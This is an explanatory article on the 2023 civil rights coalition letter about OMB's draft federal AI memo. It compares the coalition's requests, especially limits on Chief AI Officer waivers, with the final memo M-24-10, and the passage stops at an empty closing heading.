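# The civil rights coalition's 2023 comments on the draft federal AI memo, and what came of them

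## The draft memo of November 2023

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that carries out the president's policies on how the US federal government runs internally. On 1 November 2023 it released a draft memo on how federal agencies may use artificial intelligence and invited public comment. On 5 December, the last day for comments, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and 38 other organisations filed a joint letter. They supported most of the draft and asked for about a dozen changes, above all tighter limits on officials' power to waive its safeguards. OMB issued the final memo, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024.

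Federal agencies had identified over 700 uses of AI in 2023, according to the White House's *OMB Releases Implementation Guidance Following President Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Some, such as predicting natural disasters, are uncontroversial. But agencies also decide who receives benefits, who may enter the country and whom to investigate, and a faulty system in these areas can seriously harm people who may never learn that software played a part. OMB's 26-page draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), would have required agencies to put a set of safeguards in place for any AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

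### Whom the memo would bind, and on what authority

An OMB memo is an instruction from the president's management office to the rest of the executive branch. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes the AI memo as binding guidance for agencies. Friedler contributed to the memo while working at the White House. The draft applied to executive and military departments, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies, with a few exceptions such as the Federal Election Commission. It covered AI that agencies buy or build, but not the rules they write for private companies' use of AI.

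The draft also had no clause allowing a person to sue an agency for skipping a safeguard. President Biden had stated in the underlying executive order, printed on 1 November (Federal Register, 2023), that it did not create "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural" that anyone could enforce against the government. OMB meant the safeguards to add to existing law, not replace it, so someone who lost benefits because of a bad model would still have had any claims the Constitution and other statutes already provided.

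Enforcement was therefore a matter between OMB and the agencies. Agencies had to document what they had done and be ready to report it in their annual inventory of AI uses, in a periodic review, or whenever OMB asked. Some commenters proposed that OMB also tie budget approvals to compliance. In its published reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), OMB declined to commit in advance to any such penalty.

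Congress had asked for such a memo in the AI in Government Act of 2020, which directed OMB to write to the head of every agency about the use of AI. A provision reproduced on the website Syfert gave OMB 180 days to issue a draft for public comment, a period that ended in June 2021. Friedler and Selbst note that there was still no memo in 2022. That December, Congress returned to the subject in the Advancing American AI Act, which required OMB to consider the views of civil rights and civil liberties experts, among others, when writing the guidance. The act, whose text appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, also made the inventories of AI uses a statutory requirement.

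The third source was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave OMB 150 days, until 28 March 2024, to issue the memo, and it fixed much of the content. OMB was to set minimum practices for government AI that affects rights or safety, and to name specific uses that agencies must presume to have such effects. Where appropriate, these required practices were to come from two documents that had been voluntary, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House white paper of October 2022, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft appeared two days after the order, and Friedler and Selbst infer that work on it was already well under way when Biden signed.

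One commenter doubted that OMB had the statutory power to make agencies switch off non-compliant AI. In response, OMB cited both acts and its much older authority to set binding government-wide policy on information technology. From the 2022 act, it relied on a catch-all clause, in a subsection mostly about contracts, that lets the director address "any other issue or concern" relevant to the appropriate use and protection of government data. The older authority looks like the stronger legal basis.

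OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) asked the public eight questions and left commenters free to raise anything else. Three directly concerned civil rights: whether the list of presumed uses needed changes, whether the minimum practices set the right baseline, and what agencies should publish about their AI each year. The comment period ran from 2 November to 5 December 2023 and drew 208 written submissions. A few commenters asked for more time, but OMB refused, saying the comments it had received were numerous and detailed enough.

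### Which systems needed safeguards

OMB took its definition of AI from a 2018 defence statute and added guidance on how to interpret it. Technical complexity was irrelevant. A simple statistical model that learns from data counted as AI, while a program that only follows rules written by people did not. This matters because some consequential government systems are technically simple. Friedler and Selbst mention that the Department of Veterans Affairs sorts patients by risk using a set of logistic regression models, a basic statistical technique.

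Within that broad field the safeguards applied to two categories. OMB defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output "serves as a basis for decision or ..." with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on an individual or a community. The effect had to fall on one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, including freedom of speech, voting and protection from discrimination and unlawful surveillance;
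- equal opportunities, including fair access to education, housing, credit and employment;
- access to critical resources or services, including healthcare, social services and government benefits.

The output had to be a basis for the decision, but not the only one, so a system stayed in the category even if a caseworker read the file as well as the score. The final memo narrowed "a basis" to "a principal basis."

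The draft memo defined safety-impacting AI as AI that could meaningfully affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. A system could be both safety-impacting and rights-impacting.

Agencies had to check every use of AI against these definitions. Definitions leave room for argument, however, and an agency that likes its software has a reason to argue. OMB therefore added two lists of purposes for which it presumed the answer. If an agency used AI to "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome of a listed activity, the safeguards applied unless a senior official ruled otherwise. The rights list had eleven headings, some of them very long. It took in:

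- deciding whether a person is eligible for government benefits, and detecting fraud in benefit programmes;
- facial matching, licence plate readers and crime forecasting in law enforcement;
- deciding immigration, asylum or detention status, and even translating official communications to people in those proceedings;
- screening job applicants and monitoring employees at work.

The safety list included dams, electrical grids and the movement of vehicles. A system on neither list still needed the safeguards if it met either definition, and OMB encouraged agencies to draw up their own additional lists.

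Under the draft, agencies did not have to apply the minimum practices when they were only evaluating a product before buying it, examining a company's AI as the target of an enforcement action, or doing research and development. The research exception ended once a system began to inform decisions about real people. The draft also did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, which Biden's order reserved for a separate memorandum, and it exempted the Intelligence Community from the minimum practices.

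### The minimum practices

Suppose a benefits agency used a model to flag claims for possible fraud. Fraud detection is on the rights list, so the agency would have had to meet the requirements common to both categories and a further set for rights-impacting AI.

The common requirements began with an impact assessment. The agency had to state the model's purpose and expected benefit, with metrics where possible, and describe its risks, with particular attention to underserved communities. It also had to examine where the data came from, whether they suited the task, and whether they covered the range of cases the model would meet in practice. If the vendor would not hand over the data, the agency had to obtain a description detailed enough to answer those questions. The agency then had to test the model under conditions as close as possible to real use, and an agency office that had not been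 directly involved in developing the model had to review the results. The draft called this review an independent evaluation, but the agency's own Chief AI Officer could carry it out, since the reviewer had to be independent only of the development team.

Other duties continued while the model was in use. The agency had to monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effect on people, with a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification. It had to train the staff who acted on the model's output, partly to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. For decisions that posed a high risk to rights or safety, a human had to consider the matter before the AI could directly intervene. The agency also had to describe the system in plain language in its public inventory, as far as the law allowed.

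Because the fraud model affected rights, the agency then had to address discrimination. It had to find out whether the model relied on information about a class protected by federal law, such as race or sex, and it was supposed to look for proxies, meaning data that stand in for such information. It had to test whether the model performed significantly worse for some demographic groups in actual use. Where a disparity could lead to discrimination or meaningful harm, the agency had to address it. If it could not, it "should not use or integrate the AI tool". This part of the draft mixed "must" with the weaker "should", but it was stricter about models already in use. If monitoring found discrimination that the agency could not sufficiently mitigate, the agency "must safely discontinue use".

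The remaining requirements concerned the people on the receiving end:

- **Consultation.** The agency had to consult affected groups about the design and use of the model, for instance through user testing, public hearings or a request for comments. If the feedback was negative, it had to consider dropping the model, though it did not have to drop it.
- **Notice.** It had to tell individuals when AI meaningfully influenced the outcome of a decision about them, such as a denial of benefits, and give them a way to contact the agency. OMB strongly encouraged an explanation of the decision but did not require one.
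- **Human review and remedy.** A person who wanted to contest the result had to have timely access to a human being and a potential remedy, without an unnecessary burden of paperwork.
- **Opt-out.** The agency had to offer a convenient way to choose a human alternative where this was practicable. It had to do so in any case where people could reasonably expect an alternative, or where the lack of one would cause unwarranted harm.

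The draft qualified several of these duties. It required consultation and notice only "where practicable" or "to the extent practicable", and only as far as other law allowed. Some of this was hard to avoid, since police cannot reasonably notify a suspect in the middle of an investigation, and OMB suggested disclosure later, before trial. But the draft largely let each agency judge what was practicable.

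Under the draft, agencies had until 1 August 2024 to meet all of these requirements, for both existing and new systems. From that date, they had to stop using any noncompliant rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI until it complied. Because the final memo was due at the end of March, agencies would have had about four months.

### Determinations, extensions and waivers

The draft gave agencies three ways to keep a system running without the full set of safeguards.

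The Chief AI Officer, a senior official whom each agency had to designate within 60 days of the final memo, could override the presumption by finding that a system with a listed purpose did not meet either definition. None of the minimum practices then applied to that system. OMB required a documented risk assessment specific to the system and its context, and a report to OMB within 30 days. The officer could later reverse the finding. There is an obvious case for such a power, since the lists were broad enough to catch trivial uses, but the agency alone made the finding.

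Until 1 August 2024, an agency could ask OMB for an extension "of limited and defined duration" for a particular use of AI that could not feasibly comply by the deadline. The agency had to justify the request in detail, describe what it was doing about the risks in the meantime, and submit a plan for reaching full compliance.

A waiver excused a specific system from one or more of the minimum practices. The Chief AI Officer again decided, in coordination with other relevant officials, and had to issue a written decision based on a risk assessment of that system. The officer could grant a waiver only if meeting the requirement "would increase risks to safety or rights overall" or "would create an ...". A waiver on the first ground serves the same purpose as the safeguards, since a notice that tipped off a criminal, for example, might endanger a victim. The second ground instead concerns the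 agency's convenience, or at best its mission, and the draft did not define "unacceptable" or require the officer to weigh the impediment against the harm to the people affected.

A waiver lasted "for the duration of the AI's use", although the officer could revoke it at any time and had to reassess it if the conditions or context of that use changed significantly. The agency had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The agency did not need OMB's consent, and the draft gave OMB no express power to overturn a waiver.

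An agency had to apply to OMB for three more months to finish testing its fraud model, but it could skip the testing permanently if its own Chief AI Officer agreed. That officer's duties included promoting AI inside the agency and "advocating" for its benefits to the public. The post could also go to an existing official, such as the chief technology officer, who might well have championed the system.

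The draft did not settle how much of this the public would see. Starting in 2024, agencies were to report extensions and waivers in the inventories they sent to OMB, but the draft did not specify whether the published versions would include those details. That passage did not mention determinations.

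## The coalition's letter of 5 December 2023

The nine-page joint letter mainly criticised the draft's loose rules on waivers. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an alliance of more than 240 national organisations, led the effort and wrote the letter with its Center for Civil Rights and Technology, an advocacy and research hub. The hub had opened only that September, according to the Leadership Conference's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology*.

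Thirty-eight groups joined the Leadership Conference in signing its *Leadership Conference OMB AI Guidance Memo Comments* (2023). They included the National Disability Rights Network, the American Federation of Teachers, the National Consumer Law Center, civil rights organisations such as the National Urban League and UnidosUS, and technology groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Many signatories, including the League of Women Voters and the National Coalition for Literacy, do not specialise in technology.

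The central principle came from an earlier letter. On 3 August 2023, while the White House was preparing its executive order on AI, nine organisations wrote to President Biden and Vice President Harris. In the Leadership Conference's *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, they argued that any agency funding, buying or using AI must ensure that the AI "works and is fit for purpose", and that the government should not use a system unless it was "shown to be effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory".

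This puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed. The coalition said in December that proof should come first because automated systems are more likely to harm people who already face discrimination, and those people often lack the resources to respond.

The August groups also argued that "AI systems that are biased are broken". This is a shrewd argument to make to procurement officials, who can reject a product that does not work without being civil rights lawyers. It is weaker statistically, because a model can be accurate on average and still fail one group badly. In December the coalition addressed this by insisting that any definition of "safe and effective" is meaningless unless it explicitly includes being non-discriminatory.

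The August groups had asked Biden for more than the draft later offered. They wanted the whole *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* to be binding on agencies, contractors and grantees, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security, and they wanted agencies to collect only the personal data they needed. In Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023), a US Chamber of Commerce official objected that a binding Blueprint would not help American competitiveness and would contradict what the White House had said when it launched the Blueprint.

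By December much of the Blueprint was in the draft. The coalition repeated the August requests on federal grants, inventories and annual reports, but left out those on national security and data collection. Four of the nine August signatories signed again: the Leadership Conference, the Center for American Progress, the Center for Democracy & Technology, and UnidosUS.

### What the coalition wanted to keep

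About half of the letter's argument supports the draft. The Leadership Conference and its partners named elements that "should not be diluted" in the final version. They endorsed the broad list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting, because agencies were adopting AI so widely. They also endorsed the power to add to the list, because new systems appear quickly and agencies find new purposes for old ones.

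They also wanted OMB to keep the duty to consider disparate impact, meaning harm that falls more heavily on one group, intended or not. The requirements they considered sound included impact assessments, real-world testing, independent evaluation, monitoring, staff training, consultation with affected groups, and remedies. They valued the inventories as a way to hold agencies accountable.

The coalition argued that these practices were not radical. It pointed out that European AI regulation and many companies' own "responsible AI principles" contained similar ones, and that people already expect someone to identify and reduce the risks of other regulated products. It also argued that AI would make government more efficient only if the people affected trusted its decisions and were not harmed by them.

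The letter offers less evidence than argument. Its endnotes cite research and journalism on harms in nine areas, from housing to policing, but the body does not describe any system that went wrong. The coalition also read the draft generously in places. It praised "requirements for explainability", although OMB had only encouraged agencies to explain their decisions. It also endorsed independent evaluation without noting that an agency's own Chief AI Officer could carry it out.

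### Limits on waivers

The most detailed request concerned the Chief AI Officer's power to excuse systems from the safeguards. The coalition thought that the draft gave this official "significant control" and that the final memo should include a check on it. It asked for:

- an appeal to another senior official when there is disagreement about a waiver;
- reconsideration when test results or experience indicate that a system is causing harm, with the agency suspending the system until it has re-evaluated it;
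- an expiry date, so that the agency has to look at the system again;
- consideration of less rights-impacting alternatives before the officer grants a waiver;
- public reporting of the waivers granted.

Reconsideration would have changed the draft most, because evidence of harm would have been enough to reopen a waiver and stop the system in the meantime, even if the agency had not changed how it used the system. With an expiry date, a waiver would have lapsed unless an officer renewed it, rather than continuing until an officer ended it. Without public reporting, the other checks would have been of little use to outsiders, because they would not have known which waivers existed to challenge.

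The coalition did not specify who could appeal, whether the senior official would work at the same agency, or how long a waiver should last. It asked for "greater clarity" and limits on the grounds for waivers but did not propose a definition of the "unacceptable impediment" to agency operations that could justify a waiver.

The coalition also wrote of "waivers or exceptions" throughout the letter without defining an exception. It probably meant the term to include determinations, because it wanted more certainty about the factors officials use when they exclude a system from the rights-impacting category.

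### The other requests

Several of the coalition's requests would have given the public a say in decisions that the draft left to officials. One would have let communities ask an agency to evaluate whether a system affected rights or safety. The coalition reasoned that the people subject to a system are often best placed to identify its harms. According to Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum* (2024), a summary of nine groups' filings, only the Leadership Conference asked for this. However, the coalition did not propose requiring agencies to answer communities' requests.

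The coalition also wanted agencies to set up regular programmes for seeking community input. It said inventories should contain enough understandable information for ordinary people to judge whether an agency was following the memo, and that each agency should publish an annual report on its progress.

To help agencies do the work, the coalition also asked for full funding of the new governance structures, including civil rights offices. It wanted guidance for staff, written with public input, on acceptable testing and "tolerances", meaning how large a gap in results between groups an agency may accept before it has to act. The draft instructed agencies to look for "significant" disparities but gave no threshold, so two agencies could find the same gap in the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The coalition did not suggest a threshold either. It also asked that any new standards for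 audits or risk assessments be checked against the Blueprint and the executive order, so that the technical work would still serve equity.

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023), a civil rights law organisation that filed its own comments, asked for the same guidance on tolerances, but also wanted the memo to state that no amount of unjustified algorithmic discrimination is acceptable. The two requests are consistent only if a tolerance applies to measured gaps, some of which arise by chance or have a lawful explanation, and not to discrimination itself.

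Two further requests would have extended the safeguards beyond federal agencies. In one, the coalition asked OMB to make clear that the memo covered federal grants, especially those to state and local governments, but it did not explain why. The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2023), reported in a separate filing that local housing authorities had used federal crime-fighting grants for AI surveillance. In Scott County, Virginia, it said, cameras with facial recognition scanned passers-by for people barred from public housing. A federal agency running such cameras itself would have had to apply the memo's minimum practices.

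State and local bodies make most decisions about public benefits, so the coalition asked for guidance to help federal agencies develop best practices for the programmes they oversee. It also objected that the draft's rules on notice and remedy fell below what constitutional due process requires.

The National Health Law Program (2023), a public interest law firm that signed the letter and also filed its own comments, explained the legal basis for this objection. Under the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, an agency must explain a benefits decision well enough for the person affected to understand it and know what the agency relied on. Because the draft only encouraged explanations, officials could follow it fully and still violate the Constitution. The firm worried that they would mistake the minimum practices for their entire duty.

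The coalition also asked agencies to consider how AI affects people with disabilities. It said that systems should meet accessibility standards, and that agencies should remember that disabled people are not a uniform group and that language differences can also exclude people. It recommended hiring staff with disabilities who understand disability rights law, and putting disabled people on AI teams to prevent harm.

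The coalition's vaguest request was for a mandate to "innovate for good" by using AI on problems such as health disparities and food insecurity. It wanted the memo to prioritise "equitable innovation", with metrics to keep the focus on public benefit, but did not propose any.

### Separate filings that went further

The coalition did not ask for penalties for agencies that broke the rules or for an outright ban on any use of AI. By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted OMB to prohibit several uses, including emotion recognition and social scoring, and the Brennan Center for Justice wanted an external oversight body, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. A joint letter has to suit everyone who signs it, which may explain the coalition's caution. Some signatories made more detailed requests in their own filings.

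Neither the ACLU nor the Legal Defense Fund signed, although the letterhead of the Leadership Conference (2023) lists the leaders of both among its board members. Both supported the draft overall, as the National Health Law Program did, and all three shared the coalition's concern about waivers. Their proposals differed in detail:

| | Coalition | ACLU | NAACP Legal Defense Fund | National Health Law Program |
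|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the coalition's letter | – | No | No | Yes |
| Check on the officer | Appeal to another senior official | Possible review by the agency's AI board, its civil rights officials or OMB | Prior consent of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the agency's civil rights officers | OMB power to override or give final approval |
| Duration | Expiry date, length not given | Possible time limit | Limited period, such as one year, then a fresh assessment | Time limit, length not given, with regular review |
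| Grounds | More clarity and limits | Definitions and examples; ordinary administrative burden not enough | A definition; no waiver that risks violating constitutional or statutory rights | More detailed guidance |

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's consent rule is the most demanding of these checks, because lawyers outside the agency would have to agree before a waiver took effect. It would also be slow, because one division of the Justice Department would have to consider waivers from across the government. The Fund wanted the same rule for determinations. It was also stricter than the coalition on alternatives. The coalition asked agencies only to consider less rights-impacting alternatives before granting a waiver, while the Fund wanted agencies to be required to adopt a less discriminatory option even if it appeared to cost materially more or performed slightly worse.

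The ACLU raised a problem that the coalition had missed. Idaho used an algorithm to set Medicaid benefits, and it denied benefits or cut them, sometimes by more than 30 percent, without explanation. After a court fight, the ACLU's Idaho affiliate learned that the system was a set of formulas in a basic Excel spreadsheet. Because the draft excluded purely rule-based programs, the safeguards might not have applied to a tool like this even if the memo had covered federal grants. The National Health Law Program also wanted OMB to drop the exclusion.

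The ACLU also wanted the safeguards to cover intelligence agencies and national security systems that affect people in the United States, as far as the law allowed. The August groups had raised this point, but the coalition had dropped it. The ACLU asked OMB to consider requiring agencies to notify people before using AI on them, not only after a bad result. A disabled job applicant who learns of an automated test after failing it has lost the chance to ask for an accommodation.

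Four coalition signatories, including the American Federation of Teachers, also joined a second letter that the Center for American Progress (2023) and 20 other groups filed the same day. The groups wanted OMB to add AI that affects union organising to the rights-impacting list, and to require federal guidance before agencies widely enabled generative AI in their office software.

The National Health Law Program made some of the toughest demands of any coalition member. It wanted consequences serious enough to deter agencies from neglecting their reviews of rights-impacting AI, and a mechanism for OMB to stop agencies from using non-compliant systems. It proposed making compliance with the memo a condition of federal funding for state programmes. Federal officials already certify the computer systems that states use for Medicaid, so they could apply the rules during certification. It also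 argued that where the Constitution requires an explanation, an agency must not use a system that cannot provide one, even if the obstacle is technical difficulty or a vendor's intellectual property.

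## The final memo compared with the coalition's requests

In M-24-10, OMB fully adopted only one of the coalition's requests, a requirement that agencies publish their waivers. It partly adopted several others, often by encouraging what the coalition wanted it to require, and did not adopt the rest. It also rewrote several provisions the coalition had asked it to keep. The table compares the requests in the Leadership Conference's letter with the text OMB issued on 28 March 2024.

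| The coalition asked for | M-24-10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of waivers | Public summary of each waiver and determination, with reasons, as far as law and policy allow | Adopted |
| Appeal to another senior official | No appeal | Not adopted |
| Expiry date for waivers | No expiry date, but yearly certification | Not adopted |
| Reconsideration, and suspension of the system, on evidence of harm | Reassessment after significant changes in use; yearly certification | Partly adopted |
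| Less rights-impacting alternatives considered before a waiver | No such test | Not adopted |
| Clearer limits on the grounds for waivers | Same two grounds, still undefined | Not adopted |
| A way for the public to request designation | None | Not adopted |
| Coverage of federal grants | Encouragement in a footnote | Mostly declined |
| Due process and best practices in public benefits | Reminder of existing legal duties; no guidance on benefits | Partly adopted |
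| Regular programmes of public engagement | Stronger consultation on rights-impacting AI only | Partly adopted |
| Understandable inventories and yearly progress reports | Plain-language entries; no yearly progress report | Partly adopted |
| Consideration of disabled people | Additions to the presumed uses; no separate duty | Partly adopted |
| A mandate for socially useful AI, with metrics | Encouragement, without new metrics | Partly adopted |
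| Guidance on testing and tolerances | Shared testing resources; no thresholds | Partly adopted |
| Full funding of governance and civil rights offices | Agency heads must consider what resources they need, as in the draft | Not adopted |
| New standards checked against the Blueprint and the executive order | Blueprint recommended as a source of extra practices, as in the draft | Not adopted |

### Waivers

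In its response to comments, OMB acknowledged the concern that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion, and addressed it mainly by requiring public disclosure. By 1 December 2024, and every year after, each agency had to certify that its waivers were still valid and publish a summary of each one with its justification. An agency with no waivers had to say so publicly. The same rules applied to determinations, which the draft had only required agencies to report to OMB.

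OMB also deleted the sentence that let a waiver last as long as the AI was in use, and it barred Chief AI Officers from delegating waiver decisions. The ban on delegation makes one senior official answerable for each waiver, but it does not require anyone else to review the decision.

Yearly certification is weaker than an expiry date, because M-24-10 does not specify what happens to a waiver that an agency fails to certify. According to OMB's response, the Chief AI Officer certifies waivers, so the official who granted a waiver also reviews it. OMB noted that some commenters wanted time limits, or no waivers at all, but did not explain why it rejected those ideas.

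OMB's plan already required each major agency to set up an AI Governance Board, chaired by the deputy secretary and including civil rights officials. The board could have heard appeals, but OMB gave it no express role in waivers and cut its required meetings from four a year to two.

Evidence of harm alone did not require the officer to reassess a waiver; only a significant change in the conditions or context of use did. But a waiver excused an agency only from the requirements it named. Unless the officer had also waived the duty to mitigate emerging risks, the agency had to stop using a system if its risks exceeded "an acceptable level" and the agency could not reduce them enough. This duty, which was also in the draft, provided some of the protection the coalition wanted, but the agency decided what was acceptable.

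OMB kept both grounds for waivers and still did not define an "unacceptable impediment" to agency operations. It also added that an officer could waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering one would impose "undue hardship on the agency".

The final memo limited extensions from OMB to one year, with no renewals, but it set no final deadline for systems excused by their own agencies.

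OMB refused to commit to budget penalties for agencies that did not comply, and it declined to make funding depend on proof that agencies spent dedicated money only on managing AI risks. It noted that the relevant statutes and orders did not specify such consequences. So publicity was the main new check on an officer who granted waivers too freely.

### Grants and public benefits

The coalition had asked for clarity on grants. OMB answered in a footnote that agencies did not have to include the minimum practices in their criteria for awarding federal money, though it encouraged them to consider doing so. It reasoned that AI statutes and Biden's order concerned agencies' own use of AI, so financial assistance was outside the memo's scope.

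That explains why OMB did not compel agencies to attach conditions, but agencies were still free to do so where other law allowed. The gap in coverage could still be large. For example, OMB added the monitoring of public housing tenants to the presumed uses, but a local housing authority that bought facial recognition cameras with a federal grant would not have had to follow the memo.

On due process, OMB repeated that existing law still applied. It considered a single, more demanding notice rule impractical because government decisions vary so much. M-24-10 tells agencies to follow any existing duty to explain a decision and, where applicable, to inform people of their right to appeal. This reminder should help officials who might otherwise assume the memo lists all their legal duties. But M-24-10 does not require an explanation where no other law does. OMB also dropped the draft's line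 strongly encouraging agencies to give one.

OMB also weakened the right to human review by adding the words "where practicable". It let agencies use their existing appeals to meet the requirement. This is sensible in benefits programmes that already have hearings, provided the hearing examines what the AI did. OMB did not add guidance for the programmes that states run with federal oversight. A council of agencies would share templates and lessons, but OMB did not direct it to work on public benefits.

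### Public participation and the smaller requests

OMB strengthened the consultation requirements in most respects. The draft had required agencies to consult affected groups only "to the extent practicable", and OMB removed that qualification. It also told agencies to seek feedback from the wider public where appropriate, and to ask people how the agency should apply the safeguards.

The consequences of negative feedback are less clear. Under M-24-10, an agency "should not" use AI if the agency itself concludes that it would do more harm than good, and OMB explained that negative feedback alone did not oblige an agency to stop. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* described a stronger rule, under which agencies had to pause AI if consultation suggested that it would do more harm than good.

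These duties began only once an agency had classed a system as rights-impacting, which made it more serious that M-24-10 had no procedure for communities to request an evaluation. OMB did not discuss the idea in its response. If an agency wrongly left a system out of that category, it also avoided the duty to consult the people who could have pointed out the mistake. Those people could check the inventory to see which systems the agency had classed as rights-impacting, but the agency did not have to answer a challenge.

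The inventories improved modestly. OMB required plain-language descriptions and told agencies to publish aggregate figures on systems they did not list individually, including those at the Department of Defense. It did not require the annual progress report the coalition wanted. As in the draft, agencies had to publish compliance plans every two years, but the plans did not have to show results. OMB refused requests for stricter inventories because other laws already limited what agencies could publish.

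The changes for disabled people were scattered. OMB expanded the list of presumed uses to include protective actions for disabled people and decisions about reasonable accommodation at work. It required opt-outs to be accessible. It extended the entry on machine translation beyond immigration, but only to communications with legally binding responses and to live interpreting that informs a decision. It did not require agencies to examine how each system affects disabled people, or to hire staff with disabilities for AI work.

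OMB gave examples of performance measures, such as accuracy and precision, that agencies should compare across demographic groups in testing, but it still did not say how large a gap was too large.

### Changes to provisions the coalition wanted kept

The most important change was to the definition of rights-impacting AI. The draft covered AI whose output served as "a basis" for a decision, but OMB changed this to "a principal basis" and did not define the phrase. The decision also had to concern a specific individual or entity, whereas the draft had included effects on a community. Sending more police to a neighbourhood because of a forecast affects everyone who lives there, but an agency could argue that it is not a decision about any particular resident.

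Crime forecasting remained on the list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting, so the safeguards applied to it by default. The list stayed broad, and OMB added uses such as gunshot detection and copying a person's voice without consent. However, the narrower definition made it easier for a Chief AI Officer to determine that a system was exempt. OMB also no longer encouraged agencies to draw up their own lists of presumed uses, although the coalition had valued the power to add new ones. Instead, it told Chief AI Officers to work with civil rights officials to identify rights-impacting AI.

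OMB worded the discrimination rules more firmly in the final memo, M-24-10, but narrowed when an agency had to give up a tool. Under the draft, an agency "should not" use a tool if it could not adequately mitigate a harmful disparity between groups. M-24-10 required the agency to stop using the AI for decisions, but only if it could not adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination. The agency still had to test for significant disparities and mitigate those that caused harmful bias or decreased equity. But if mitigation failed and the disparity was lawful, this rule no longer called for giving up the tool.

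OMB narrowed the notice rules in one respect and strengthened them in others. The draft had required individual notice, "where practicable", of any decision that AI meaningfully influenced. The final memo required it only for adverse decisions resulting from AI, but removed the words "where practicable". It also required agencies to give timely notice to people using a service that relied on AI if the AI was likely to affect them, and recommended giving this notice before the AI acted wherever feasible.

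M-24-10 weakened the opt-out requirement. The draft had required an opt-out wherever people could reasonably expect a human alternative. M-24-10 called an opt-out "especially critical" in those cases but required it only where practicable. It also exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct criminal investigations.

OMB moved the deadline from 1 August to 1 December 2024. It said many commenters, whom it did not identify, considered August too aggressive. The change gave agencies about eight months instead of four, which may have reduced the need for waivers but left people unprotected for longer.

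Industry had sought some of these changes. SIIA, a trade association for nearly 400 software and information companies, complained that OMB was "defining virtually all applications as high-risk". Its *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association in Response* (2023) asked OMB to exclude AI that was "incidental or accessory" to a decision, and to limit notices and opt-outs in fraud detection and law enforcement. The "principal basis" test and the fraud exemption from the opt-out both brought the final memo closer to SIIA's requests.

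OMB also rejected some of the industry's requests. SIIA wanted self-assessment to replace independent evaluation for most systems, but OMB kept independent evaluation. OMB also named "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that requires notice, the opposite of what SIIA wanted. SIIA supported measures to advance equity but doubted that they were practical during design and development. When OMB changed the discrimination rules, it linked the changes to a different dispute, over whether agencies should collect more demographic data. It decided to focus on data that agencies already had.

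### A fraud model under the three versions

Suppose the benefits agency's Chief AI Officer waives the fraud model's test for disparities between demographic groups, on the ground that collecting the data would seriously disrupt payments. A year later, a legal aid group finds that the model flags claimants with limited English far more often than others, and that most of these flags are wrong. The agency has not changed how it uses the model.

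Under the draft, the agency would have reported the waiver to OMB within 30 days, but the legal aid group might never have learned of it. The officer would not have had to reassess the waiver, which would have lasted as long as the model unless the officer revoked it.

Under the coalition's proposal, the officer would first have considered less intrusive options, such as checking a random sample of claims. A colleague who disagreed might have appealed to another senior official. The public would have known about the waiver. Given the new evidence, the agency would have stopped using the model until it had re-evaluated it. Even without that evidence, the waiver would eventually have expired.

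Under M-24-10, the legal aid group could normally read a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, unless the agency withheld them to protect sensitive information about fraud investigations. The group could publicise its findings before the yearly certification, but the same officer could certify the waiver again and the model could keep running. The agency would still have to monitor the model for discrimination, unless the officer had waived that too. Without the original test, however, it would have little to compare later results with.

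The officer might not need a waiver. If investigators review every flag before the agency stops a payment, the officer could determine that the model's output is not a principal basis for the decision. The agency would have to publish that determination, but none of the minimum practices would apply.

### How much influence the letter had

OMB did not name any commenter in its response to the 208 submissions, so the record does not show which letter persuaded it. Many groups had made similar requests. The Center for Democracy & Technology's summary of nine groups' priorities lists eight that wanted a tighter waiver process, and four, including the Leadership Conference, that wanted an annual report on waivers. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget on Draft Guidance* (2023) also called for stricter standards and oversight.

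Similar wording also doesn't prove that the coalition influenced the memo. The coalition had asked agencies to use AI against problems such as food insecurity and health disparities, and OMB added a passage encouraging AI that would "reduce food insecurity" and "improve public health". This is one of the closest matches between the letter and the new text, but OMB presented the passage as a response to people who feared that it was overpromoting AI and to others concerned about the environment.

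OMB did not adopt the public route to designation, the only request that the summary attributes to the Leadership Conference alone. It also did not adopt a similar proposal from the Center for American Progress to let the public suggest new presumed uses. This is consistent with OMB responding more to pressure from many groups than to any one letter, though a single case is weak evidence.

Several organisations nevertheless saw their own work in the final memo. Public Citizen's *New Guidance for Government AI Use Includes Critical Protections for Civil Rights* welcomed the consultation rules as an answer to the consumer group's own call. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law pointed to parts of its model AI bill. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Building an AI Future That Is Safe for All of Us* more modestly described the memo as reflecting the feedback of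 civil rights and public interest groups in general, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

### Reactions in March 2024

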